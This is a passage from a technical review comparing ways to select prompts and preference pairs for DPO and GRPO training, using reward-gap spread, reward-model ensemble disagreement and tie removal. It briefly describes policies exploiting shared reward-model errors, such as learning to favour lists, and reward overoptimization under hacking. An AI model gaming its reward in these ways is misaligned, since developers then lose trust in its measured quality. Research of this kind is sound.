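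Qi and colleagues justify the rule with the weight in DPO's gradient, which shrinks as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' implicit rewards grows. This weight depends on the model being trained, but the gaps used for selection come from another model, so the rule can work only if pairs that are hard for one model are also hard for another. They offer some evidence for this. When they computed the gaps with three different families of models, reward models trained on the three selections had similar accuracy, from 74.9% to 75.9%.

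The rule also uses the sign of the gap, so the smallest gaps are large negative ones, where the model that computes the gaps strongly prefers the rejected response. If that model disagrees with a fifth of the labels, for example, the whole selected 10% consists of disagreements, and none of the pairs has to have a gap near zero. Some of these disagreements will be labelling errors, which could explain why the strictest selection did badly. On SHP, reward models trained on the smallest-gap 5% reached an accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the smallest-gap 10%. A lack of data is an unlikely cause, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and the 6,100 pairs selected from UltraFeedback were enough for 73.3%.

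Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, found a clear case of this problem. A reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above a correct one, while the policy's implicit reward favored the correct answer by 5.5. A rule that subtracts the signed implicit gap from the reward gap gives this pair 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and so treats a labelling error as excellent training data. Huang and colleagues use absolute values instead:

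$$M_{AP} = |r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)| - |\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)|$$

Here $r$ is the external reward and $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The same pair now gets 0.7, below the average of 1.3. The measure is highest when the reward model gives the two responses very different rewards but their implicit rewards under the policy are almost equal.

This formula also shows why a small implicit gap and a wide spread of external reward can both be useful. When Huang and colleagues trained models on 40% of the pairs in a version of UltraFeedback, selecting pairs with either large external gaps or small implicit gaps produced better models than selecting at random. Combining the two criteria worked best, beating random selection on Arena-Hard by 4.7 points for a Llama model and 7.1 for a Gemma model. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the two kinds of gap, so selecting pairs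 with small implicit gaps isn't the same as selecting for low external spread. Qi and colleagues' result therefore doesn't contradict the high-spread results.

But researchers disagree about implicit gaps too. *Less is More* gives low priority to any pair with a small gap from either source, and Muldrew and colleagues kept the pairs with the largest implicit gaps.

### Prompts, judges and the authors of the responses

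This leaves RIP and *AIR* on one side and the high-spread results on the other. The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Judge | Better spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena | 5 from the policy | Skywork | Wide |
| Ye and colleagues | UltraFeedback, mostly rewritten | 6 from the policy | ArmoRM | Wide |
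| Huang and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 5 from the policy | ArmoRM | Wide |
| Yu and colleagues | WildChat | 64 from the policy | ArmoRM | Narrow |
| Yu and colleagues | HelpSteer2 | 2 from other models | People | Narrow |
| *AIR* | ShareGPT | 5 from several models | Llama 70B | Narrow |

The judge is the easiest explanation to rule out. Experiments that used ArmoRM appear on both sides, and *AIR* got nearly the same result from two judges. Yu and colleagues also tried RIP with a language model as the judge, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 40.1% to 44.3%. (That run says little about the gap filter, which required a gap of at most 1. Rejected responses already needed a grade of at least 8 out of 10, so no gap could exceed 2.)

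The source of the prompts might explain some of the disagreement, though one result counts against it. WildChat is full of fragments and unclear requests, whereas UltraFeedback is curated, so a wide spread might reflect confusion in WildChat and useful variety in UltraFeedback. High-PVar prompts should then have a smaller lead over random ones when the prompts are raw user messages. Guo and colleagues found the opposite when they tested such messages from Chatbot Arena Conversations. The lead on length-controlled AlpacaEval averaged 3.0 points there, compared with 0.8 for UltraFeedback. The explanation could still be partly right if WildChat has many more unusable prompts than Chatbot Arena, but neither group measured this.

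Differences between the models that wrote the responses could explain the *AIR* and HelpSteer2 results. When several models answer, wide spread may only mean that one of them was weak, and the policy may learn to tell the models apart by style rather than learn what makes an answer good. As some evidence of such shortcuts, *AIR* found that training went much worse when every chosen response came from the policy and every rejected one from other models, or the reverse, than when the two were mixed. But this can't explain the WildChat result, because the policy wrote all 64 responses.

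Even so, RIP keeps some of its benefit when the responses come from a model other than the policy. When Yu and colleagues used responses from the 8-billion-parameter model to filter prompts for the 70-billion-parameter one, the larger model's Arena-Hard score rose from 70.5% to 76.7%. This was half the improvement from using the larger model's own responses. Much of what the filters detect must therefore be a property of the prompt or a weakness that the two Llama models share.

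### Sixty-four samples instead of five

With 64 responses, the best-worst gap picks up failures that a sample of five would usually miss. If this difference were what reversed the effect of spread, RIP should stop working with few samples. Yu and colleagues tested the full method with different numbers of responses, and the gain in validation reward was smaller with fewer responses but didn't disappear.

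| Validation reward | 8 responses | 16 responses | 32 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 0.1821 | 0.1827 | 0.1829 | 0.1831 |
| After RIP | 0.1860 | 0.1878 | 0.1882 | 0.1898 |
| Gain | 0.0039 | 0.0051 | 0.0053 | 0.0067 |

This test used all three filters together, so the gap filter alone might have behaved differently. On HelpSteer2, however, prompts with narrow gaps did better with only two responses per prompt. The number of samples probably changes the size of the effect more than its direction.

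Wide-gap pairs may also become less useful as the number of samples grows. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves that, for reward models trained on pairs chosen from $N$ samples, the difference in learned reward between any two responses grows linearly with $N$. Larger differences are easier to learn, so a policy could soon have little left to learn from such pairs. When Xiao and colleagues paired the best response with the worst, the AlpacaEval results of Llama-3-8B-Instruct declined as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200. The best-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting.

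### A very bad worst response

The best-supported explanation is that a wide reward gap often means the rejected response is very bad. RIP's results suggest this, since the two tests of the rejected response produced most of the gain. The reward of the best response mattered less: keeping the half of the prompts whose best response had the highest reward gave a validation reward of 0.1839, compared with 0.1857 for the half whose worst response had the highest reward.

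*AIR* found a similar result when it selected pairs by the difference between the two responses' grades. Pairs with a difference of 4 or more did worst, 5.42 points below pairs with a difference of 2 or 3.

This explanation may also partly reconcile RIP with PVar. Suppose that 63 of a prompt's 64 responses are equally good and one is terrible. RIP drops the prompt because the best-worst gap is wide. But a rare failure barely affects PVar, which is at most 0.008, so a developer who kept high-PVar prompts would drop it too. Both rules can therefore drop prompts with rare failures, even though RIP seems to select for low spread and PVar for high spread. They still differ on prompts where the policy does well half the time and badly the other half.

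This explanation is incomplete, because Ye et al. and Huang et al. used the same measure as Yu et al. but found wide gaps useful. With five or six samples, a wide gap more often reflects differences between ordinary responses, but no experiment has tested whether that is enough to reverse the result.

A bad rejected response may do harm because it makes the pair too easy to teach the policy much, or it may be a sign that the prompt is not worth training on. The first explanation can't account for all of the harm, because the gap filter still helped when Yu and colleagues paired the best response with one from the bottom quarter instead of the very worst. The second explanation fits the script fragments and the requests that the model refused.

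### The best spread may be in the middle

None of these experiments shows that prompts with almost no spread are good. The narrow half of Yu and colleagues' data includes prompts with gaps just below the median, and the low-variance group in *AIR* includes responses whose grades differ by 2 or 3 points, so DPO can still learn plenty from both selections.

Very small differences seem to be harmful. In *AIR*, pairs that differed by 1 point did 1.29 points worse on average than pairs that differed by 2 or 3. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs in which both responses were well above average and one standard deviation apart, the length-controlled win rate was 34.6%, compared with 48.2% for pairs four standard deviations apart. RIP's results may reflect the same problem. The narrowest quarter by gap did slightly worse than the narrowest half, even though that quarter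 had 5,000 prompts, more than the full method needed. On HelpSteer2, however, the narrowest quarter and narrowest half scored almost the same.

If a moderate spread is best, the pool of prompts determines whether the wide or the narrow half works better. The wide half contains more of the useful prompts when many prompts get nearly identical responses, and the narrow half does when there are many failures. Both sets of results could then be correct. This is still a hypothesis, because the evidence comes mainly from pairs, and nobody has compared several bands of prompts, from near-zero to very wide spread, while holding everything else constant.

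### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would separate a prompt's spread from the quality of its worst response. A developer could take 20,000 prompts each from WildChat and UltraFeedback and sample 64 responses to each prompt from one policy. The developer would then measure spread on half of each prompt's responses and draw training pairs from the other half. Without this split, a single response that scored low by chance could both widen a prompt's measured spread and become its rejected response.

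The developer would sort the prompts into four bands, from almost no spread to very wide, and train on equal numbers from each band in three ways:

1. Pair the best response with the worst, as most of the existing experiments did.
2. Do the same, but choose prompts so that the worst responses have the same distribution of rewards in every band.
3. Choose pairs with the same reward gap from the three upper bands, by taking responses that are closer together for wide-spread prompts.

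If wide spread is harmful because the prompts are vague, narrow bands should perform better in all three versions. If the harm comes from bad rejected responses, narrow bands should perform better in the first version and lose their advantage in the second. If models learn more from wide-spread prompts, those prompts should perform better in the second version. If they also performed better in the third, that would show that the prompts themselves matter, not only the reward gaps within their pairs.

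Each version would also need a random selection of the same size, several training seeds and a second reward model to check the ranking. Repeating the sort with only five of the responses would show how much the number of samples matters. The developer should also test whether the trained models still refuse harmful requests, because a filter could score highest on all the usual benchmarks by removing every prompt that calls for a refusal.

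## Does disagreement among reward models identify more useful prompts?

A wide spread of scores can come from real differences in quality or from one reward model's mistakes. Scoring the same responses with several reward models (an ensemble) can help tell these apart, because models that make different mistakes disagree. There is a good argument for buying preference labels where the models disagree if the labels will be used to train a better reward model, but the evidence on language data is weak. A careful experiment on summaries found no gain over random selection, and an experiment that selected DPO prompts this way was too small to show whether it helped.

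### Wide gaps and disagreement

Suppose three reward models score the same two responses. The table shows four possible outcomes. A positive difference means the model scored the first response higher. Disagreement is the variance of the Bradley-Terry prediction across the three models.

| Pair | Score differences | Average difference | Average predicted preference | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
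| Clear | +3, +3, +3 | 3 | 95% | 0 |
| Contested | +2, 0, −2 | 0 | 50% | 0.097 |
| Tied | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Lopsided | +6, +4, +2 | 4 | 95% | 0.003 |

A developer who selects for reward spread would take the clear pair, which has a wide gap and no disagreement among the reward models. One who selects for disagreement would take the contested pair, where the models disagree strongly but the average gap is zero. With only one of these models, the contested pair could look like a win for either response or a tie, depending on the model.

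The three models' score differences are as far apart for the lopsided pair as for the contested pair. But for the lopsided pair, all three models give the same response a high probability of winning, so their disagreement about the preference is 36 times smaller. A measure based on raw score differences would treat the two pairs as equally uncertain.

### What more labels can settle

The contested and tied pairs both have an average prediction of 50%. For the tied pair, the models agree that half of people would choose each response. The responses might be two wedding speeches, one funny and one sentimental, and asking another 1,000 people would only confirm that tastes differ. But for the contested pair, at least two of the three models are wrong, and more labels would show which.

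Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, use the standard names for this distinction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels themselves, which no amount of data removes. For $K$ models with predictions $p_k$ and average $\bar p$, the variance of a single label splits exactly into two parts:

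$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k(1-p_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(p_k-\bar p)^2$$

The first term on the right is the inherent part, and the second is the disagreement in the table. The total is 0.25 for both pairs. All of it is inherent for the tied pair, but for the contested pair 0.153 is inherent and 0.097 is removable. This split is only an estimate, because it assumes that the models differ about everything the data don't determine.

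The inherent part is often large. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) put the typical agreement rate between human annotators at 60% to 75%.

### Building an ensemble

An ensemble is useful only if its members can make different mistakes. Researchers have tried several ways to make them differ:

- **Random seeds.** Coste and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of a pretrained model on the same data. The seed changed only the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data.
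- **Resampled data.** Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained each member on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. Gleave and Irving instead gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 at random, so each member used about half of the data.
- **Small trainable parts.** Training several output heads on one frozen language model, as in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), is cheap. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, used low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and trained a separate adapter for each of three members.
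- **Separate pretraining.** Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. This is the most expensive option.

The reward models also need a common scale, because each one can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. One model might score two responses 5 and 4, and another might score them 1 and 0. Both score the first response 1 point higher than the second, but their scores for each response are 4 points apart. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each training pair toward zero.

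Units can differ too. Christiano and colleagues normalized each member's scores before averaging them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, subtract each judge's average score and divide by a scale factor, using prompts that they set aside for this calibration. (They use "judge" for any model that scores responses.)

### One score per prompt

Disagreement among reward models is measured on a single response or a pair of responses, so ranking prompts requires combining several values for each prompt. One option is to take the variance across reward models of the predicted preference for each pair of sampled responses, then average it over the pairs. A constant added to all of a model's rewards cancels, but differences in scale between the models still affect the result.

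Afrin and Shihab work with single responses. If $r_j(x,a)$ is the calibrated score from judge $j$ for response $a$, and $R(x,a)$ is the average over $J$ judges, then the disagreement is

$$D(x,a) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(r_j(x,a)-R(x,a)\big)^2$$

The prompt's score is the average of $D$ over its sampled responses, so that one odd response doesn't decide whether the prompt is selected.

Calibrating each judge over a whole dataset does not remove its constant offsets on individual prompts, and Afrin and Shihab prove that these offsets increase the expected disagreement. Suppose one judge is more generous on a coding prompt and scores two answers 1.5 and 0.5, while another scores them −0.5 and −1.5. $D$ is high, at 1 for both answers, but both judges prefer the first answer by one point. Some prompts may therefore rank near the top even though the judges agree on which response is better.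 Subtracting each judge's average for the prompt before calculating $D$ would fix this.

*AERO* (2026) measures disagreement without relying on the reward models' scales. Each model in the ensemble votes for the response it scores highest, and the disagreement is the entropy of the votes. With five models, a unanimous vote has an entropy of 0 bits and a 3–2 split has 0.97 bits. However, the votes can also split when two excellent responses are nearly tied for the top, and the choice between them then hardly matters.

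### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among reward models to train simulated robots and Atari players. Their annotators compared video clips one to two seconds long. The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it would show to a person, had three reward models predict the winner of each pair, and kept the pairs whose predictions varied most.

Christiano and colleagues tested their rule, which selects queries by disagreement, by replacing it with random selection. They used simulated labels, 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game. Selecting by disagreement helped in some tasks and hurt in others. Gleave and Irving count improvements in about three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and suggested choosing queries by the expected value of the information instead.

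*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes ensemble disagreement as the most common criterion based on uncertainty. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, built disagreement sampling into their annotation platform but noted that random sampling is competitive in many control environments.

### No gain on summaries

Gleave and Irving tested the method on text. They started with 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and hid the labels. At each step, the system drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of one, until it had 4,096 labels. The reward model had 417 million parameters. They compared four ways of choosing from the 16:

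- at random
- the comparison with an average prediction closest to 50%
- the comparison with the highest predicted reward according to one randomly picked ensemble member
- the comparison with the highest variance across the ensemble

None of the other three rules was significantly more accurate than random choice over five training seeds. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and in tests of the reward models on summaries of news articles.

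To find out why, they trained a model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. This gave them the exact probability of each label, so they could calculate each ensemble's true error and compare it with the ensemble's disagreement. The rank correlation was only 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. They suspect that the members were too similar because all came from one pretrained language model. In the robotics and Atari experiments, by contrast, the reward models did not start from a shared language model.

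The weak correlation may not be the whole explanation. If disagreement and error were normally distributed, rank correlations of 0.25 to 0.36 would typically put the comparison with the most disagreement out of 16 at about the 68th to 75th percentile of error. So the selected comparisons should have been harder for the model than random ones, but a single noisy human label on a hard comparison may do little to improve the model's predictions on other comparisons.

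There was also little room for improvement. A reward model of the same size trained on the full dataset matched the human choice only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that random sampling may work unusually well on a task as narrow as summarization.

### More varied ensembles and better criteria

Eisenstein and colleagues' results support the suspicion about shared pretraining. Their 25 reward models for each task and model size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but differed much more on responses optimized to score well. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different best responses out of 16 more than half the time, and models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more. Disagreement also grew as reinforcement learning changed the policy, so a ranking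 of prompts by disagreement would go out of date during training.

A more varied ensemble also produced better responses. When summaries were chosen from a set of samples by reward score, the win rate over the starting policy was 90% using the average score of separately pretrained models, 87.3% using the average score of models that shared pretraining, and 85.3% using single reward models. But these experiments used ensembles to guide a policy rather than to select labels, so they don't show that separate pretraining would have reversed the result on summaries.

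Sun and colleagues found that selecting responses by both ensemble variance and influence on the policy worked better than using either criterion alone. They collected the responses that a policy wrote during reinforcement learning, kept the half with the highest ensemble variance, and then kept the half of those with the most influence on the policy, estimated from gradients. GPT-4 graded the remaining quarter, and they used the grades to refine the reward model. Its accuracy on a helpfulness test was 69.3%, compared with 66.4% for retraining on a randomly chosen quarter. They also observe that many high-variance responses are of little value. Their method selects responses to grade, so the benefit may not carry over to selecting prompts.

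Researchers also disagree about whether near-ties are worth labeling. Gleave and Irving argue that a prediction close to 50% often reflects inherent uncertainty, which makes the label uninformative. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead chooses pairs with small reward differences because they are the most ambiguous, and reports more accurate reward models than existing methods produced.

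Both arguments are partly right. If the models' score differences for a pair have a small variance $v$, one label provides about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar p(1-\bar p)\,v$$

units of information about the true difference. The factor $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ is largest at a near-tie, but the result is zero if the models already agree that the responses are tied. The best pairs to label are therefore both contested and close on average. Information gain, the criterion behind this formula, is the state of the art for simple reward models according to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, but it is harder to calculate for large neural networks.

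### DPO prompts selected by disagreement

Afrin and Shihab applied disagreement to the selection of DPO prompts, starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. Each of three rounds went as follows:

1. Sample several responses to every prompt from the current policy.
2. Calculate each prompt's average disagreement $D$ and select the prompts with the highest values.
3. Label pairs of responses by the judges' average score, dropping pairs that are nearly tied.
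4. Train with DPO on a fixed number of pairs.

A second policy went through the same procedure with randomly selected prompts. A judge that took no part in selection or labelling then scored both policies on 120 test prompts. The policy trained on prompts selected by disagreement scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 in three pairs of training runs, an average of 0.023. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the result is compatible with a useful gain, no effect or some harm.

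Afrin and Shihab used an exact test that cannot give a significant result with three pairs of runs. The test compares the observed average difference with the averages produced by every combination of positive and negative signs. Three differences have eight such combinations. Even if all three differences are positive, two combinations (all positive and all negative) are at least as extreme as the result, so the p-value is 0.25 however large the gains are. At least six pairs of runs would be needed for a p-value below 0.05.

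Afrin and Shihab also planned a control matched on initial reward, but didn't run it. Its comparison prompts would have the same distribution of average scores before training as the high-disagreement prompts, without being selected for disagreement. This control matters because judges may disagree more on hard prompts, where the policy's responses score poorly. If the matched prompts trained an equally good policy, any advantage of the high-disagreement prompts over random selection would come from their difficulty. Afrin and Shihab also planned controls for length and for the size of the training updates, but didn't run those either.

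Another problem with the procedure is that the labels come from the same judges that disagree, with no outside information to show which is right. The contested pair in the first table has an average difference of zero, so step 3 would discard it. The policy trains instead on other responses to the same prompts, where the judges' average may be less reliable than on prompts where they agree.

### Mistakes that every judge shares

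Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the judges make. Afrin and Shihab analyze a simple case in which each judge's error is a shared part $c$ plus an independent part $u_j$ of its own. For $J$ judges,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u_j)$$

Suppose there are four judges, their shared error has a variance of 1, and each judge's own error has a variance of 0.2. The average score then has an error variance of 1.05, and the expected disagreement is 0.15. If there is no shared error but each judge's own error has a variance of 2, the expected disagreement is ten times as large, at 1.5, but the error variance of the average falls to 0.5.

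Afrin and Shihab also prove that the error that judges share can't be identified from their scores alone without further assumptions. They found that four reward models from three families reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would. But they measured error against another reward model, whose mistakes make the four look more alike than they are.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that trained policies learned errors shared by the reward models in an ensemble. In a dataset of helpful answers, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models, about half of the policy's answers were lists. The reward models agreed in favoring lists, so selecting prompts by disagreement would not have brought the problem to human labellers.

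### Choosing for labels, for training or for trust

Whether high disagreement makes a prompt useful depends on what the prompt is for. If people or a stronger model will label its responses to improve the reward model, high disagreement is a sensible criterion because the labels can resolve the disagreement. The main difficulty is then building an ensemble whose disagreement tracks its errors.

The case is much weaker for training a policy against a fixed reward model. The policy learns from differences in the training reward between responses to a prompt. Disagreement from other reward models suggests that this reward may be wrong but doesn't change it, so the clear pair in the first table is more useful here than the contested one. If people label the pairs and the policy trains on their choices with DPO, the labels add new information. But the ensemble's disagreement reflects uncertainty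 in the reward models, which may differ from what the policy has yet to learn.

For detecting scores that a developer shouldn't trust, high disagreement is a reason to discount a response. Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the ensemble variance from the average score:

$$R_{\text{UWO}} = \text{average score} - \lambda \cdot \text{variance}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a response that three models score 3, 3 and 3 keeps its reward of 3. A response with scores of 6, 3 and 0 has the same average but a variance of 6, so its reward drops to 0. Coste and colleagues used this rule to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses and measured quality with a larger reward model instead of human judgment. Final quality was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, choosing by the plain average eventually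 made the responses worse, but the penalized score prevented this.

Other tests found little benefit from the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and found that the plain average usually did about as well as more cautious rules. Afrin and Shihab compared rules for choosing among 32 answers to school math problems, and no rule picked significantly more correct answers than the plain average of five judges.

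A developer could apply the same idea to filter DPO prompts, keeping those where the average reward gap between the best and worst responses is large and the reward models rank the two in the same order. This would remove some of the spread caused by one reward model's mistakes. None of these experiments tested such a filter, and it would still keep prompts on which all the reward models make the same mistake.

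## What is gained and lost by discarding prompts whose responses all score alike?

Discarding prompts whose responses all score alike increases the number of useful prompts in each batch of a reinforcement-learning run, but the developer has to generate many responses that never affect the policy. The measured gain in accuracy over ordinary GRPO ranges from zero to 8 points. The rule also discards some prompts that the policy occasionally solves, so it matters whether they can return later. Nearly all the evidence comes from math problems with answers that a program can check.

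### Ties in DPO and in reinforcement learning

DPO needs a chosen and a rejected response, and tied scores give no basis for picking them. Picking at random would only add noise. *ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) dropped tied prompts when training a math model with DPO on the model's own answers. It sampled eight answers per problem and averaged the DPO loss over every pair of one right and one wrong answer. With $k$ right answers there are $k(8-k)$ such pairs, which is 16 for an even split, 7 when one answer is right, and none when all eight are right or all are wrong.

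Exact ties are common with right-or-wrong rewards or whole-number grades, but rare with fractional scores.

In GRPO, a tied group, in which all responses receive the same reward, produces no update but still takes up space in the batch. If 400 of the 500 prompts in a batch are tied, only 100 affect the update, and averaging over all 500 makes it a fifth as large as it would be if none were tied. Its standard error relative to its size is also about 2.2 times as large, because it depends on a fifth as many prompts.

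### DAPO's dynamic sampling

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, made tie removal a standard step in reinforcement learning for math. Its developers call the step dynamic sampling, and it works like this:

1. Draw 512 prompts and sample 16 responses to each from the current policy.
2. Compare each final answer with the known correct one.
3. Drop every prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong, and store the rest.
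4. If fewer than 512 prompts are in store, draw more and repeat.
5. Update the policy on the full batch.

The developers started from Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model, and added five changes to GRPO one at a time. The first four raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 30% to 42%, and the fifth, dynamic sampling, raised it to 50%. This was the largest gain from any single change, but 8 points on 30 problems is only two or three more problems solved.

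Two later experiments tested dynamic sampling on several benchmarks. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO and DAPO using the same loss, so dynamic sampling was the main difference between them. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) added dynamic sampling to GRPO and kept the number of updates the same.

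| Experiment | Model | Accuracy without dynamic sampling | With | Responses, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2 | 42.9 | 3.0 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5 | 27.8 | 3.0 times |
| Le and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 31.1 | 32.9 | 2.5 times |
| Le and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | 49.6 | 5.3 times |

These gains are much smaller than DAPO's 8 points, and the runs needed several times as many responses. When Le and colleagues gave both methods the same number of responses, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with dynamic sampling, at 30.6%. The 8-billion-parameter model did far worse, at 35.1%, even though its run used 50% more responses than GRPO's. It initially solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch, so filling one batch with useful prompts took about 50 times as many prompts, and the run made 32 updates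 instead of GRPO's 1,056.

Dynamic sampling has roughly the effect of a larger batch. A prompt whose responses all score alike adds nothing to GRPO's update, whether or not the developer drops it, so sampling five times as many prompts and training on all of them would push the policy in nearly the same direction as filtering. Filtering keeps the number of useful prompts constant and saves computation by not processing the tied responses during the update.

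A larger effective batch should make training faster or steadier, but it does not necessarily produce a better final model. *Prompt replay* (2026) gives some evidence of this. The method stores prompts that recently gave a strong signal and samples new responses to them later. Replay greatly reduced the number of prompts whose responses all scored alike and raised accuracy sooner than the baseline, but final accuracy was similar.

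### How often the rule discards a solvable prompt

If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent responses are all right or all wrong is

$$P(\text{tie}) = p^n + (1-p)^n$$

| Success rate | 8 responses | 16 responses | 32 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 30% or 70% | 6% | 0.3% | below 0.01% |
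| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | below 0.01% |

A tie among eight responses is weak evidence that the policy cannot solve a prompt or has already mastered it. A policy that solves a problem 31% of the time gets all eight answers wrong 5% of the time. With 16 responses, a policy with a 17% success rate has the same 5% chance of getting every answer wrong, and with 32 responses, so does a policy with a 9% success rate.

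Skipping a prompt once because its responses all score alike loses no learning in GRPO, since the tied group would have produced no update. Removing the prompt permanently can lose learning, because a later group might have mixed scores. In DAPO, a discarded prompt can return on the next pass through the data. A problem with a 10% success rate has a 57% chance of producing a mixed group of eight on each visit, and a 92% chance of doing so at least once in three visits. A DPO pipeline that samples and filters its prompts only once, before training, permanently drops any prompt whose first group is tied.

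### Thresholds for scores that are not right or wrong

The rule is harder to apply when a response can earn partial credit. Zhang and Stratos gave a reward of 1 for a right answer in a box, 0.1 for a wrong answer in a box and 0 for anything else. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong and one of them also lacks the box. A filter that removes only exact ties keeps this prompt because the rewards differ. GRPO then gives each of the seven boxed answers an advantage of 0.38 and the other one −2.65, the same advantages that seven right answers and one wrong one would get. This strongly trains the policy to use the box but does not train it to solve the problem.

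DAPO filters prompts by counting right answers instead of comparing rewards. Its reward includes a penalty for very long responses, so a group in which every answer is right can still have unequal rewards.

When a reward model scores the responses, there are no correct answers to count, so the developer has to decide how small a difference in reward is too small. One way to set this cut-off is to use the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the gap between the best and worst responses into the percentage of people who would agree with the label. A gap of 0.1 corresponds to 52% agreement, 0.4 to 60%, and 0.85 to 70%. A developer who required 60% agreement would drop the question about the capital of Australia, which has a gap of 0.2, and keep the wedding speech. The cut-off works only if the reward model's scores are on the scale that the formula assumes.

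A threshold matters more in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation gave the Australia prompt advantages as large as those of the wedding speech. A developer could instead add a constant to the standard deviation before dividing. With a constant of 0.5, the largest advantage would fall from 1.41 to 0.18 for the Australia prompt, but only from 1.37 to 1.02 for the wedding speech. This would reduce a prompt's influence gradually as its scores approach a tie, instead of discarding the prompt below a cutoff. None of the experiments on tie removal compared thresholds for continuous scores, so there is no tested value to recommend.

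### Avoiding the cost of wasted responses

Dynamic sampling takes more compute as the policy improves. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (*Act Only When It Pays*, 2025) found that the share of useful prompts fell to about 20% late in the training of a 7-billion-parameter math model. Dynamic sampling then has to generate about five times as many responses as it uses. Generating responses took 156 of the run's 178 hours.

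Their method, GRESO, predicts ties from a prompt's history. If the last $z$ visits to a prompt all ended in ties, GRESO skips it with probability

$$1 - p_e^{\,z}$$

where $p_e$ is the chance of trying the prompt again after one tie. If $p_e$ is 0.5, GRESO skips the prompt half of the time after one tie and 87.5% of the time after three. It adjusts $p_e$ during training to keep about a quarter of the sampled prompts tied, and uses separate values for all-right and all-wrong prompts so that it tries the hard ones more often. History is a good guide because over 90% of the tied prompts in a typical pass had also been tied before. GRESO saves little on the first pass, though, when no prompt has a history.

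*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (DEPO; Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to predict the policy's success rate from the text of the problem. The small model is trained alongside the policy, using the results of each batch. After its first 100 training steps, the policy receives only prompts with a predicted success rate between 20% and 80%.

Zhang and colleagues' method, AR3PO, generates four responses to each prompt, then four more if none of the first four is right. If all eight are wrong, it looks for a right answer that the policy gave to the same problem earlier in training and includes that answer's reward when calculating the advantages. Without the stored reward, all eight wrong answers would have advantages of zero. Including it raises the group's average, so the remaining wrong answers get negative advantages and become less likely.

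| Method | Model | Accuracy | Accuracy of dynamic sampling or DAPO | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRESO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.5 | 57.8 | 6.3 million responses instead of 13.1 million; 88 hours instead of 178 |
| DEPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.4 | 39.8 | 530 GPU hours instead of 905 |
| AR3PO | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1 | 42.9 | 4.2 times fewer responses; about 200 seconds of generation per step instead of 500 |

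All three methods score within half a point of the one that uses more compute. Zhao and colleagues also tried DAPO's other changes with their own filter in place of dynamic sampling. This combination reached 40.3% accuracy in the same 530 GPU hours, so full over-sampling doesn't seem necessary.

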